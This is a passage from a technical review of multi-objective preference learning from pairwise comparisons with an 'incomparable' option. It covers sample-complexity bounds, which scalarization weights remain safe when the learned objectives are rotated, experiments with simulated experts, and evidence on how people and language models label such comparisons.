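When logistic regression fits a single linear reward, the error in the $k$ weights normally falls as $\sqrt{k/N}$. For this fit, $k$ independent feature differences are enough, far fewer than the MOBT condition requires. Banghua Zhu, Michael Jordan and Jiantao Jiao analysed it in 2023. Drago and colleagues point out that such guarantees usually contain a factor that grows exponentially with the range of the scores, so rare answers are also a problem for a single reward.

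Choosing questions well can reduce the number of comparisons needed. *Online Compatible Reward Identification from Preference Feedback* (Drago, Mussi and Metelli, 2026) studies a learner that can construct any two trajectories and ask which is better. The learner must find a single reward value for each action in each state at each step, including those a good policy would avoid. With $S$ states and $A$ actions, there are $SA$ state–action pairs to compare at each of the $H$ steps.

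If the expert never makes mistakes, the learner has to find the order of these pairs at every step. A learner that fixes all its questions in advance needs $H \cdot SA(SA-1)/2$ of them in the worst case, which is 24,500 for 10 states, 5 actions and 20 steps. If it can use earlier answers to choose the next question, the task becomes a sorting problem, and the lower bound drops to the order of $H \cdot SA \log_2(SA)$, or about 5,600 here. Skipping one necessary question can be as bad as asking none, because all the reward might depend on that comparison.

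If the expert could report exact Bradley–Terry probabilities, 980 questions would be enough, one fewer than the number of state–action pairs at each step. Each probability reveals a reward difference, and a chain of differences links all the rewards at that step. With ordinary noisy answers, the learner has to estimate each probability by repeating the question, and the errors add up along the chain. Let $\varepsilon$ be the permitted error in the reward and $V$ the smallest value of $p(1-p)$ in the best chain, where $p$ is the chance that the first trajectory wins. If the rewards are not too large, the learner needs at most about

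$$\frac{S^4 A^4 H \log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2 V^2}$$

answers, apart from logarithmic factors. In the same example, with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and the best possible $V$ of ¼, the expression is about 600 billion. This is an upper bound, and nobody has shown that a learner needs so many.

The bound is lowest when the two trajectories in each question have similar rewards. To estimate the log-odds of one pair with a standard error of 0.1, the learner needs 400 answers if the rewards are equal, 5,700 if they differ by 4, and 2.2 million if they differ by 10. Drago, Mussi and Metelli find this counterintuitive and see it as a possible drawback of the Bradley–Terry model.

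But the advice to compare similar trajectories depends on their setting, in which each question changes one state–action pair. If the learner can also choose how much a feature differs, very similar trajectories are a poor choice. In the driving example, each kilometre adds 1 to the aggregate utility. When only two answers are possible, the best question for estimating that weight compares trips that differ by 2.4 km, where the expert prefers the longer trip 92% of the time. One such answer gives about as much information about the weight as 176 answers on trips that differ by 100 metres.

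A similar calculation applies to conflict in the MOBT model. Suppose the learner knows $\alpha = 1$, $\beta = 0$ and $\gamma = 0.5$, and wants to measure the strength of a conflict between two trips with the same aggregate utility. The most informative difference is about (4.4, −4.4), where the expert answers "incomparable" 82% of the time. At (10, −10) the answer is almost certain, so it gives little information about the strength of the conflict. Drago and colleagues suggest choosing informative pairs to save the expert's time, but do not analyse how many answers this would save with four possible labels.

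### When the learner can measure the objectives

The problem is easier if the objectives are known and each trial returns a noisy measurement of all of them. *Learning the Pareto Set Under Incomplete Preferences* (Karagözlü, Yıldırım and colleagues, 2024) studies this case for a finite list of options. The user specifies in advance a cone of differences that count as improvements. For Pareto dominance, the cone contains all vectors without negative entries. A wider cone lets a large gain on one objective outweigh a small loss on another. In one example, three anaesthetics are all Pareto-optimal when judged on potency and ease of synthesis, but a wider cone leaves only diazepam, which is slightly harder to make than propanidid but far more potent.

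Their algorithm measures the options repeatedly and drops those that are clearly dominated. With high probability it keeps every optimal option, and any other option that it keeps is within $\varepsilon$ of being optimal. For $n$ options, the number of measurements is at most of order

$$\frac{n\,\beta_2^2\,\sigma^2}{\varepsilon^2},$$

apart from a logarithmic factor, where $\sigma$ is the noise level and $\beta_2$ depends on the shape of the cone. For Pareto dominance, $\beta_2$ is 1. In this setting a lower bound is known, and it nearly matches. The permitted error therefore falls as $N^{-1/2}$, the rate that the $1/N$ argument gives for the parameters of the MOBT model.

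The constants are pessimistic here too. For ten options, two objectives, $\sigma = 1$, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and a 5% chance of failure, the explicit upper bound is about 7 million measurements. The lower bound is about 3,000 times a constant that Karagözlü and colleagues do not specify.

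## Are the resulting policies good by the expert's own objectives?

Even with unlimited answers, the learner finds only one of many reward matrices that predict the expert's answers equally well. This is harmless if the policies trained on that matrix are also Pareto-optimal under the true one. With two objectives they are, as long as the learner does not assume too small a conflict sensitivity $\gamma$. With three or more, whether they are depends on how far the scalarization weights are from equal.

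### From a reward vector to a set of policies

The planner uses the learned matrix $\hat{\mathbf{M}}$ by picking scalarization weights $\mathbf{w}$, training an agent on the single reward $\mathbf{w}^\top\hat{\mathbf{M}}\varphi(s,a)$, and repeating this with other weights. Each round of training maximises $\mathbf{w}^\top\hat{\mathbf{M}}\psi(\pi)$, where $\psi(\pi)$ is the average of the features $\phi(\tau)$ over the trajectories that policy $\pi$ produces. The resulting policies form a front.

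As the first section showed, maximising weighted sums can miss part of the Pareto front when random mixtures of policies are not allowed. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) and *In Search for Architectures and Loss Functions in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also describe this limit. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) proves that when mixtures are allowed, the attainable utility vectors form a convex polytope, a solid with flat faces and corners. Every Pareto-optimal policy then maximises some weighted sum of the utilities.

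Even on a polytope, trying many weights usually finds only the corners. Take the policies from the first section with expected (speed, safety) utilities (9, 2), (6, 6) and (2, 9), and allow random mixtures of them. The planner chooses (9, 2) if the weight on speed is above 4/7, (2, 9) if it is below 3/7, and (6, 6) in between. A fair coin toss between the first two policies gives (7.5, 4), which is also Pareto-optimal. But this mixture is optimal for the planner only when the weight on speed is exactly 4/7, where it ties with (9, 2), (6, 6) and every other mixture of the two. *A Single Deep Preference-Conditioned Policy for Learning Pareto Coverage Sets* (2026) notes that such ties leave the target ambiguous and can make the policy switch abruptly as the weights change.

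A user whose utility is a weighted sum needs only the corners. They form what Hayes and colleagues call a convex coverage set, which contains a best policy for every choice of weights. But a user who wants the fastest policy with a safety of at least 4 needs (7.5, 4), which is not a corner. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* favours another method, Tchebycheff scalarization, which minimises the largest weighted shortfall from the best attainable value on each objective. It can select (7.5, 4), with a weight of about 0.77 on speed.

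### What the learned weights do to the true objectives

The planner chooses weights for the learned objectives, but the expert cares about the true ones. Drago and colleagues work out how the two are related. The expert's answers leave the conflict component open up to a scale $c$ and an orthogonal transformation $\mathbf{U}$, where $c$ is the true $\gamma$ divided by the one the learner assumes. For any weights $\mathbf{w}$,

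$$\mathbf{w}^\top \hat{\mathbf{M}} = \tilde{\mathbf{w}}^\top \mathbf{M}, \qquad \tilde{\mathbf{w}} = \frac{\mathbf{1}}{d} + c\,\mathbf{U}^\top\!\left(\mathbf{w} - \frac{\mathbf{1}}{d}\right).$$

Training with weights $\mathbf{w}$ on the learned objectives is therefore the same as training with weights $\tilde{\mathbf{w}}$ on the true ones. To get $\tilde{\mathbf{w}}$, we subtract equal weights from $\mathbf{w}$, rotate or reflect the difference, multiply it by $c$, and add equal weights back. The entries of $\tilde{\mathbf{w}}$ always sum to one, but some can be negative.

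With two objectives, the mixtures from the earlier section are weights on the expert's true objectives. Putting all the weight on the first learned objective gives true weights of (0.75, 0.25) at $c = 0.5$, which is legitimate, but (1.5, −0.5) at $c = 2$. Because the second set gives safety a negative weight, the planner would reject a policy that is 1 unit faster and 4 units safer than its current one, scoring the change at $1.5 - 2 = -0.5$.

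With three objectives, negative weights can appear even when the learner knows the true $\gamma$. For example, the half-turned matrix turns (3, 0, 0) into (−1, 2, 2). Putting all the weight on the first learned objective then gives true weights of $\left(-\tfrac{1}{3}, \tfrac{2}{3}, \tfrac{2}{3}\right)$ on speed, safety and comfort, so the agent earns reward for being slow.

### Which weights are safe?

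A policy that maximises a sum with strictly positive true weights is Pareto-optimal, because any policy that dominated it would have a higher sum. The planner therefore needs weights that stay positive under every possible transformation. If $\mathbf{w}$ is at distance $r$ from equal weights, no true weight can be lower than

$$\frac{1}{d} - \sqrt{\frac{d-1}{d}}\;c\,r.$$

If $c \le 1$, this is positive whenever $r < 1/\sqrt{d(d-1)}$. With three objectives, the possible weights form a triangle with equal weights at its centre. The unknown transformation rotates or reflects the triangle about its centre, which can move its corners outside the original triangle, but the largest circle that fits inside stays in place.

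| Number of objectives | Safe distance from equal weights | Most weight that a safe choice can give one objective | Share of all possible weights that are safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.707 | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 0.408 | 67% | 60% |
| 4 | 0.289 | 50% | 30% |
| 10 | 0.105 | 20% | 0.06% |

With two objectives, the safe distance covers the whole range of weights. Every policy that the planner finds is then also optimal for some legitimate weights on the true objectives, and if $c = 1$ the planner can find all such policies. (Exactly at the safe distance, a true weight can be zero. The planner may then return a policy that another one matches on some objectives and beats on the rest.)

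When the objectives are weighted equally, the planner finds exactly the policies that maximise the true aggregate utility, however many objectives there are. This is because the transformation only rotates or shrinks the weights' departure from equality, which is zero in this case.

Safe weights can still produce a policy the user did not intend. Suppose a user of the half-turned matrix sets weights of (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) to emphasise speed. These are within the safe distance, so the policy is Pareto-optimal. But the true weights are about (0.07, 0.47, 0.47), which place almost no emphasis on speed.

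### Outside the safe region

To measure how bad a policy can be, Drago and colleagues call it $\varepsilon$-Pareto-optimal if no other policy is better by more than $\varepsilon$ on every objective. Let $B$ be the range of the objective that varies most, meaning the gap between its best and worst expected utility over all policies. With three objectives, every policy that the planner finds at distance $r$ is $\varepsilon$-Pareto-optimal for

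$$\varepsilon = \frac{\eta B}{1+\eta}, \qquad \eta = \max\left\{0,\ \sqrt{\tfrac{2}{3}}\;c\,r - \tfrac{1}{3}\right\}.$$

The proof relies on at most one of the three true weights being negative, with size at most $\eta$. Suppose one weight equals $-\eta$, and a rival policy is better by more than $\varepsilon$ on every objective. The two positive weights sum to $1 + \eta$, so they raise the rival's score by more than $(1+\eta)\varepsilon$. The negative weight lowers it by at most $\eta B$, which equals $(1+\eta)\varepsilon$. The rival would then score higher, which is impossible because the planner chose the policy with the highest score. A negative weight closer to zero only helps the rival.

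The worst case puts all the weight on one learned objective when $c = 1$, which gives $\eta = 1/3$ and $\varepsilon = B/4$. At $c = 0.75$, $\varepsilon$ is 14% of $B$, and at $c \le 0.5$ it is zero because the shrunken triangle fits inside the safe circle.

Drago and colleagues show with a small example that this bound cannot be improved. In a driving version of it, a car can stay parked, which scores (0, 0, 0), or make a trip that scores (10, 2.4, 2.4) on speed, safety and comfort. With the half-turned matrix and all the weight on the first learned objective, the trip scores

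$$-\tfrac{1}{3}(10) + \tfrac{2}{3}(2.4) + \tfrac{2}{3}(2.4) = -0.13,$$

so the car stays parked. If the trip's gains in safety and comfort were above 2.5, a quarter of the largest range, the car would go. Randomising does not help, since any chance of making the trip lowers the score.

In this example, the parked car gives up the entire range of speed, although the guarantee limits its shortfall to a quarter of that range. The two are consistent because $\varepsilon$ bounds only how much another policy can gain on all the objectives at once, and the loss on a single objective can be as large as $B$.

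The mistake would not be clear from the expert's answers. With $\gamma = 0.5$, $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$, the expert prefers the trip 98% of the time, and the half-turned matrix predicts the same rate. Under that matrix, the trip differs from staying parked by (−0.13, 7.47, 7.47). The trip is worse on the first objective, but by so little compared with its gains on the other two that the model still predicts a clear preference. Someone looking at the learned front would see the parked car as a legitimate extreme option.

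The safe region also applies only to weighted sums. Tchebycheff scalarization compares the learned objectives one by one, so it can fail even with equal weights. In the parked-car example, it selects a policy that makes the trip 98% of the time and stays parked the other 2%, which is worse on every true objective than always making the trip. This cannot happen with two objectives and $c \le 1$, because each learned objective is then a mixture of the true ones with non-negative weights. A policy that dominates another on the true objectives therefore also dominates it on the learned ones, so any method that finds Pareto-optimal policies for the learned objectives is safe.

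With four or more objectives, several true weights can be negative at once. For example, putting all the weight on one of four learned objectives can produce true weights of (0.68, 0.68, −0.18, −0.18). Drago and colleagues prove no bound on the shortfall in this case and describe their guarantees as vacuous beyond three objectives. That is too pessimistic for weights close to equal, because these remain safe for any $d$. Their argument also works outside the safe region if $\eta$ stands for the total size of the negative weights. At $c = 1$, the worst shortfall is then a third of $B$ for four objectives and 52% of $B$ for ten, and it approaches $B$ as the number of objectives grows.

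### The cost of assuming a high conflict sensitivity

Overestimating $\gamma$ keeps $c$ below 1, which makes the policies safer but causes the planner to miss some good ones. The guarantee covers only the quality of the policies that the planner finds.

With two objectives, speed and safety, the true weight on speed only varies from $(1-c)/2$ to $(1+c)/2$ as the planner tries every learned weight from 0 to 1. If the learner assumes $\gamma$ is at its upper limit of 0.707 when the true value is 0.07, $c$ is about 0.1 and the true weight stays between 0.45 and 0.55. Of three policies with (speed, safety) values of (9, 2), (6, 6) and (2, 9), the planner then finds only (6, 6), and nothing in the data shows that the other two are missing. It can find all three only if $c$ is above 1/7.

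With three objectives, an expert who satisfies the model's requirements has a $\gamma$ between 0.306 and 0.612. If the learner assumes a $\gamma$ of 1.22, $c$ is therefore at most 0.5, and every choice of weights is safe. But the planner then explores only 6% to 25% of the true weights, depending on the true $\gamma$. Assuming 0.612 and using only the weights inside the safe circle is better, because this covers 15% to 60% of the true weights.

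### With a finite number of answers

A learner with finite data has a matrix that is only close to one of the equivalent ones. Drago and colleagues show that this adds a further shortfall to the policies. Let $\epsilon_m$ and $\epsilon_S$ be the bounds from the previous section on the errors in the column totals and in the matrix $\mathbf{S}$, let $\gamma_0$ be the value that the learner assumes for $\gamma$, and let $\gamma^*$ be the true one. For weights within the safe distance, every policy found is $\xi$-Pareto-optimal, where

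$$\xi = \Lambda\left(\frac{\epsilon_m}{d} + \frac{1.1\,r\,\epsilon_S}{\gamma_0\,\gamma^*\,\sigma_{\min}}\right).$$

As before, $\Lambda$ is the length of the longest feature difference, and $\sigma_{\min}$ is the strength of the true conflict in its weakest direction. The result covers two or three objectives and requires that $\gamma_0$ not exceed the dominance limit.

At equal weights, $r$ is zero, so errors about conflict do not matter. In the grid task, where $\Lambda$ is about 28, an error of 0.01 in the column totals then causes a shortfall of at most 0.14 on both objectives. Away from equal weights, the second term grows with $r$ and is large if two objectives nearly always rise and fall together. With three objectives and weights outside the safe circle, the total shortfall is at most $(\eta B + \xi)/(1+\eta)$.

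The published bound on $\xi$ has the same slow $N^{-1/4}$ rate as the parameter errors. If the learner stops at a local minimum of the loss, the bound also contains a term that does not shrink with more data and grows with the share of "incomparable" answers. The guarantee is therefore weakest for the experts the method is meant for, those who often see conflict between objectives.

For two objectives, Drago and colleagues show how to remove this term by solving a finite set of convex problems and keeping the best solution. With three features and 1,000 "incomparable" answers, there can be about 500,000 problems. The number grows exponentially with the number of features, so the method is infeasible for the grid task, which has 25 features.

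### What do equal weights assume?

The result for equal weights is the most reliable, but it depends on what the aggregate utility means. The aggregate adds the objectives with equal weight, in units determined by the expert's choices rather than by the engineer. One unit of any objective is the amount that multiplies the odds of "first is better" against "second is better" by $e$, or about 2.7. In the driving example, an extra kilometre and 10 fewer seconds of tailgating each do this, so the aggregate values them equally. Measuring distance in miles would change the entries of $\mathbf{M}$ but not this trade-off.

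As with a single reward fitted only to clear pairs, this rate comes largely from the expert's mistakes on easy pairs, and the number of mistakes can depend on things other than value. Suppose the screen displays the distance of each trip, but tailgating is hard to spot. When the expert ranks two trips that differ only by 2 km in length, they now pick the longer one 98% of the time instead of 88%. This doubles the log-odds from 2 to 4, so each kilometre counts for 2 units instead of 1. A policy that maximises the aggregate will then accept twice as much tailgating per kilometre, although the expert cares no more about distance than before.

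Dominance does not depend on the units, because multiplying an objective by a positive number never changes which policy is better on it. But the units determine where equal weights lie, and therefore which trade-offs are safe. With three objectives, a safe choice can give one objective at most four times the weight of each of the others. A road authority that wants safety to count ten times as much as speed or comfort, in the expert's units, needs true weights of about (0.08, 0.83, 0.08), which are outside the safe circle. Even if the authority accepted a smaller emphasis on safety, it could not tell from the expert's answers which learned weights would produce that emphasis.

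## What have experiments shown?

The published tests of these methods all use a simulated expert, a program that draws its answers from a formula. These tests can show whether a learner recovers known rewards from a realistic number of answers, but checking whether the formula describes people requires answers from people. The evidence on how people use an "incomparable" option comes from a small number of studies of other kinds of choice.

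### The 2026 grid world

In the grid task of Drago and colleagues, the agent starts in the bottom-left cell and, at each of its 20 steps, moves to a neighbouring cell or stays put. Obstacles block the middle cells of the top and bottom rows. Each step earns three rewards, which depend on the cell the agent reaches:

- **Reach the target:** 1 in the bottom-right cell and −0.1 elsewhere.
- **Reach the top row:** 0 in the top row, and 0.1 less for each row further down.
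- **Avoid obstacles:** −0.5 next to an obstacle and 0 elsewhere.

The two-objective version has no obstacles and only the first two rewards.

For each run, an exploring agent produced 2,000 trajectories, and the simulated expert compared 5,000 random pairs. The expert followed the MOBT model with $\alpha = 1$, $\beta = 0$ and $\gamma = 0.5$. For example, with two objectives, one trajectory might go straight to the target and stay there while another goes straight up to the top row and stays. Their utilities differ by (18.7, −7.4), and this expert calls them incomparable 97% of the time.

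Drago and colleagues gave the learner $\gamma$ and fitted the reward matrix with ADAM, a gradient-based optimiser. They used 3,200 of the answers for training, 800 to decide when to stop, and 1,000 for testing. They did this ten times, with new data each time, and averaged the learned matrices.

With two objectives, the learner recovered the target reward almost exactly, apart from the arbitrary zero point. The learned reward for the other objective correctly fell from the top row to the bottom. These results are encouraging because the published guarantee is uninformative at 5,000 answers. But the learner was given $\gamma$, which removed the unknown scale. The researchers also determined the order of the objectives by matching the learned rewards to the true ones, which is impossible when the true rewards are unknown.

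With three objectives, part of the obstacle penalty appeared in the other two objectives, and the "top row" objective gave a positive reward at the target. The theory predicts this kind of mixing, because the expert's answers do not determine the rotation of the conflict component.

The averaged matrices may understate the mixing in a single run, which is all that someone using the method would normally have. After the rows are reordered, a rotation of up to 60 degrees in either direction can remain. If these rotations were spread evenly over that range, their effects would largely cancel in the average, where each learned objective would be about 88% of the true one plus 6% of each of the others. In a single run with a remaining rotation of 30 degrees, each learned objective would be 91% of the true one, plus 33% of one of the others and −24% of the third.

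Drago and colleagues present the study as an illustration of what can be identified from expert answers. They leave other environments, wrong models and irrational experts to future work. They did not train policies on the learned rewards, so the guarantees about policies remain untested.

### Three models on synthetic data

Bianconi ran more varied experiments in the thesis, using the earlier Models A, B and C. Model A measures conflict by distance from the diagonal, Model B measures it by disagreement in sign, and Model C cannot represent conflict.

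The first experiment had two objectives and three features. Bianconi drew 10,000 random feature vectors and formed 5,000 pairs, 4,000 for training and 1,000 for testing. The expert followed the same model as the learner, which was given the model's constants and only had to find the weights.

| | Weights for objective 1 | Weights for objective 2 |
|---|---|---|
| True values | 1, 2, 3 | 4, −1, −5 |
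| Learned with Model A | 1.4, 2.2, 3.3 | 5.3, −1.0, −6.2 |
| Learned with Model B | 3.3, 4.3, 5.9 | 10.8, −1.5, −11.5 |
| Learned with Model C | 1.6, 0.3, −1.1 | 2.1, 0.5, −0.4 |

(The thesis prints the last true weight as +5, which is probably a misprint. Model C's column totals are about three quarters of 5, 1 and −2, and the last total is −2 only if the weight is −5.)

Bianconi describes the weights from Models A and B as very close to the true ones apart from a scale factor. That is fair for Model A, but Model B's weights are 1.5 to 3.3 times too large, so no single factor corrects them. Since the learner knew the constants, the scale should not have been free, and 4,000 answers should have determined it much more accurately. The thesis does not explain the discrepancy.

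Model C failed to separate the objectives, as expected. Bianconi reports that its two rows always tend to become equal, because the loss has the same gradient for both. But equal gradients leave the difference between the rows unchanged, so the difference in the table probably comes from the random starting point.

Bianconi also fitted each model to answers from each kind of expert and measured the error by the Jensen–Shannon divergence. This symmetric measure averages the KL divergences of the true and the learned probabilities from their midpoint. For a question with two answers, predicting 50% gives a divergence of 0.005 when the truth is 60% and about 0.135 when it is 94%.

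| Learner's model | Expert follows A | Expert follows B | Expert follows C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.005 | 0.007 | 0.033 |
| B | 0.008 | 0.004 | 0.030 |
| C | 0.079 | 0.135 | 0.003 |

Models A and B define conflict differently but can make nearly the same predictions, so a learner could predict an expert's answers well with the wrong model. The choice of model matters more with three objectives, where only Model A allows the rewards to be rotated without changing its predictions.

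### The thesis grid world

Bianconi then used a 5-by-5 grid with similar objectives but larger rewards, which make the answers less noisy. For example, the penalty for each row further down was 0.5 instead of 0.1. A random policy produced 300 trajectories, and the simulated expert labelled all 44,850 possible pairs. At four seconds a pair, this would take a person about 50 hours.

As a baseline, Bianconi discarded the incomparable pairs, split the ties, and fitted a single Bradley–Terry reward. The fitted reward looked like an average of the objectives. This is because the simulated expert's preferences depend on the sum of the objectives whenever it ranks a pair, so the result does not show that discarding a real expert's incomparable pairs would give a fair average.

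Next, Bianconi fitted Models A and B with three objectives from ten starting points. The final losses were nearly the same each time, averaging 5,203 for Model A (standard deviation 1.1) and 13,278 for Model B (standard deviation 24). Bianconi concludes that the loss behaves much like a convex function on realistic datasets. The runs seem to have avoided bad local minima, but a stable loss does not mean that the learner found the true objectives. In Model A, for example, every rotation of the conflict component has exactly the same loss.

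The one learned matrix shown for Model A separated the objectives less cleanly than the one shown for Model B. Bianconi suggests this is because Model A's loss has more local irregularities. Rotation is a more likely explanation, since it affects Model A but not Model B, although one matrix for each model is weak evidence.

### Fewer answers and more mistakes

For the remaining tests, Bianconi mostly reports results for Model B and says that Model A's were similar. The tests use the F1 score, which combines the share of predicted labels that are right with the share of true labels the model correctly predicts, and has a maximum of 1. Model B scored 0.31 with 500 pairs, 0.28 with 1,000, 0.61 with 2,000, 0.68 with 5,000 and 0.90 with all 44,850. The learned rewards began to resemble the true ones at a few thousand pairs. The top-row objective, which takes five different values, was the hardest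 to recover.

Bianconi simulated two experts. One drew its answers from Model B's probabilities, and the other always gave the most likely answer. To imitate mistakes, Bianconi then replaced a share of the answers with a different label chosen at random.

| Share of answers replaced | F1, expert draws from the probabilities | F1, expert gives the likeliest answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.90 | 0.96 |
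| 0.1% | 0.74 | 0.95 |
| 1% | 0.78 | 0.90 |
| 10% | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| 20% | 0.64 | not reported |

The runs in the first column probably differed in something besides the number of replaced answers. If the dataset was the full one, replacing 0.1% of the answers changed about 45 labels, which could hardly lower the score from 0.90 to 0.74. The score then rose when ten times as many answers were replaced.

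The learner predicted the second expert's answers better. According to Bianconi, however, it recovered that expert's rewards less well as errors were added. At 0.1% errors, the top-row reward was still clear with the first expert but already very noisy with the second. This fits the earlier point that an expert who never wavers reveals little about how large the gaps between trajectories are.

The choice of optimiser mattered as much as most of these changes. Bianconi replaced L-BFGS, which uses estimates of the loss's curvature, with ADAM on small batches. Fitting was about ten times faster, but the F1 score fell from 0.93 to 0.69 for Model A and from 0.90 to 0.76 for Model B. The 2026 study also used ADAM, but with a step size ten times larger and up to 5,000 passes through the data instead of 150.

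All the errors in these tests are random. A real expert's errors may depend on the trajectories, for example when dark footage makes long trips hard to judge. Neither study simulated errors of this kind.

### Do people use the option when objectives conflict?

Bianconi knew of no public dataset in any field with "incomparable" labels, and no study from late 2025 or 2026 appears to have collected such labels for trajectories. But decision researchers have let people judge options incomparable in simpler comparisons.

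*Analyse expérimentale du comportement décisionnel* (Deparis, Mousseau and Oztürk, 2010) describes a planned experiment with engineering students who were about to look for a flat near their internship. Each question would show two flats, described by rent and distance from places that mattered to the student. The first round would map which combinations of rent and distance each student found equally attractive. The second would vary the conflict between the flats separately from their overall appeal, and half the students would be able to answer "incomparable".

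*When conflict induces the expression of incomplete preferences* reports an experiment in which participants answered "incomparable" more often as the two options' opposing advantages grew. When that answer was not available, they answered "indifferent" more often instead. This result is the most direct support for the MOBT model's central assumption that larger conflicts make "incomparable" more likely. It also suggests that some ties in ordinary preference data are really conflicts.

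However, the rise in "indifferent" is a problem for the MOBT model. If we remove "incomparable" from the model and rescale the other three probabilities, two trips with the same aggregate utility tie 58% of the time at $\alpha = 1$, whether they differ by (2, −2) or (10, −10). If the participants' options were about equally attractive overall, the model wrongly predicts that greater conflict does not affect the number of ties. A model fitted to answers on one form may therefore fail to predict answers on another.

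Recent labelling studies without an "incomparable" option give some idea of how consistent people might be. In *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* (2026), three people sorted 100 pairs using four labels, two of which were kinds of tie. All three agreed on 70 pairs. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and is 1 when agreement is perfect, was between 0.67 and 0.77 for any two annotators. They had a protocol with four explicit criteria, so people judging driving clips without such a protocol might agree less.

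In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of aesthetic judgments, some annotators never called a tie, while others did so in up to 25.7% of comparisons. If people vary as much in their use of "incomparable", a learner that pools their answers would need a separate $\beta$ for each person.

### Could a language model do the labelling?

Hosseini, Khanna and Wang (2026), in *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*, tested whether four language models can identify when a person's stated preferences do not settle a question. For example, a person's ranking of four items does not determine whether they prefer the first and fourth together to the second and third. On questions like this, the models identified that there was no answer at most 20% of the time. They almost always chose the bundle with the person's favourite item, even when that was its only item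 and the other bundle had 20. When one bundle was clearly better, they were nearly always right.

The models behaved differently when the researchers gave them a long list of pairwise preferences and asked about two items. The list implied a ranking of the two in some cases but not others.

| Model | Correct when a ranking follows | Correct when none follows |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 0% |
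| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 50% |
| GPT-5.2 | 17% | 97% |
| OSS-120B | 23% | 100% |

Adding "there is not enough information to decide" as a multiple-choice option helped Gemini, but led Claude to choose it even when the information implied a ranking. Newer models have since replaced the ones tested, which had to infer someone else's preferences rather than judge a conflict directly. Still, how often a model declines to rank a pair may depend more on the model and the question format than on the pair itself.

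Language models seem to use more than one criterion when they make their own judgments. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) repeatedly asked seven open-weight models to compare city populations, atomic half-lives, jokes and moral dilemmas. No single utility, however noisy, could explain the inconsistencies in their choices, and a Bradley–Terry model predicted new choices better with several components than with one. But the models had to choose each time, so it is unknown whether they would have called the conflicting pairs incomparable.

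### The missing measurement

Researchers could test what "incomparable" measures by asking people to compare recorded trajectories using all four labels. In some pairs the objectives would conflict, and other pairs would be hard to see. If people often choose "incomparable" for clear clips with large conflicts and rarely choose it for blurred clips without conflict, the label mostly measures conflict. Giving half of the participants a form without that option would show which labels people choose instead.

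In a laboratory experiment reported in *Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences* (Gerasimou, 2021), participants could select several options from each menu, and some could also decline to choose. The same method could be used to check the labels people give to pairs of trajectories against their behaviour. Selecting both trajectories would suggest indifference, while declining to choose would suggest that the person cannot rank them.

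The researchers should also show some pairs twice, several days apart. The MOBT model treats the two answers as independent draws, so it predicts how often they will match. With $\alpha = 1$, $\beta = 0$ and $\gamma = 0.5$, an expert would give the same answer twice 34% of the time for trips that differ by (2, −2), but 99% for trips that differ by (10, −10). If people repeat their answers much more often than the fitted model predicts, their answers are less random than the model assumes, and the learner cannot reliably infer the size of a utility gap from how often their answers vary.

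## What else could the expert be asked?

The expert can answer the four-way question without scoring any objective or stating a weight. But the answers don't determine which objective is which, how strongly the objectives conflict or, with three or more objectives, what the separate objectives are. Other methods avoid some of these gaps by asking the expert for more information or by assuming that the learner starts with more.

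### One pair, three questions

The table uses the earlier pair of trips that differ by (2, −2) in speed and safety, where the first trip covers 2 km more but has 20 seconds more tailgating. The third column assumes that the expert makes no mistakes. The last column assumes that the expert errs as the MOBT or Bradley–Terry model predicts, that the learner can get unlimited answers, and that the learner knows $\gamma$.

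| Question | Answer | What one error-free answer rules out | Differences that unlimited noisy answers leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which trip is better, or are they equal or incomparable? | Incomparable | Either trip being at least as good on both objectives | (2, −2) and (−2, 2) |
| Which is faster? Which is safer? | First; second | Everything except a first trip that is faster and less safe | (2, −2) |
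| Which is better if speed counts 0.7 and safety 0.3? | First | Any difference with a weighted sum of zero or less, such as (1, −3) | All those with a weighted sum of 0.8, such as (2, −2) and (0.8, 0.8) |

If each trip is equally likely to be better on each objective, the four-way question gives 1.5 bits of information on average, where one bit halves the possibilities. The two separate questions give 2 bits in total, or 1 each, and the weighted question also gives 1. The four-way question therefore gives the most information per question.

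This advantage disappears as objectives are added, because one trip is rarely better on all of them. If the objectives are independent, the four-way answer carries about 1.06 bits with three objectives, 0.67 with four and 0.02 with ten. With ten objectives, the expert would call 99.8% of pairs incomparable.

### One question per objective

Several methods ask about each objective separately. Drago and colleagues cite Safe RLHF (Dai and colleagues, 2024), which collected separate preferences for the helpfulness and harmlessness of a language model's answers. The learner can fit an ordinary Bradley–Terry model to each question,

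$$P(\text{first is better on objective } i) = \sigma(\mathbf{M}_i\,\mathbf{x}),$$

where $\mathbf{M}_i$ is the $i$-th row of the reward matrix and $\mathbf{x}$ is the feature difference. Each row is then a single-reward problem with a convex loss. No rotation is possible, since mixing speed with safety would change the predicted answers to "which is faster?".

People may also find these questions easier. Xiong and Singh (2025) argue in *Projection Optimization* that comparing the novelty, clarity or correctness of two essays is easier than saying which is better overall.

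*Preference learning along multiple criteria* (Bhatia, Pananjady and colleagues, 2020) uses a driving example to show what an overall comparison can hide. One policy is built for comfort and another for speed, and 60% of people prefer the comfortable one. But a majority prefers a coin toss between the two policies to either one alone, which could not happen if people judged a random mixture by its average value. Each policy does badly on the criterion the other was built for, while the mixture is acceptable on both.

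Bhatia and colleagues therefore collect comparisons on each criterion and ask the designer to specify acceptable win rates, such as at least 40% on both speed and comfort. Their method looks for the mixture of policies whose worst-case win rates come closest to that target. In their user study on autonomous driving, people judging the driving overall preferred the result to the policy chosen from overall comparisons.

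But in this method, the designer sets the trade-off. The expert's separate answers show which trip is faster and which is safer, but not how much speed is worth a given loss of safety. The learned rewards have units, but as with the aggregate utility, these depend partly on how easy each objective is to judge.

Xiong and Singh propose learning an objective's importance from how often people mention it when giving their preferences. This would supply the missing weights, but people may also mention an objective often because it is easy to notice.

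### Questions that state the weights

Mu, Luan and Jia (2025), in *Preference-based Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, show the expert two clips together with a weight for each objective. The expert says which clip is better under those weights, or gives a third answer that covers both equality and an unclear judgment. For whole trajectories without discounting, their model is

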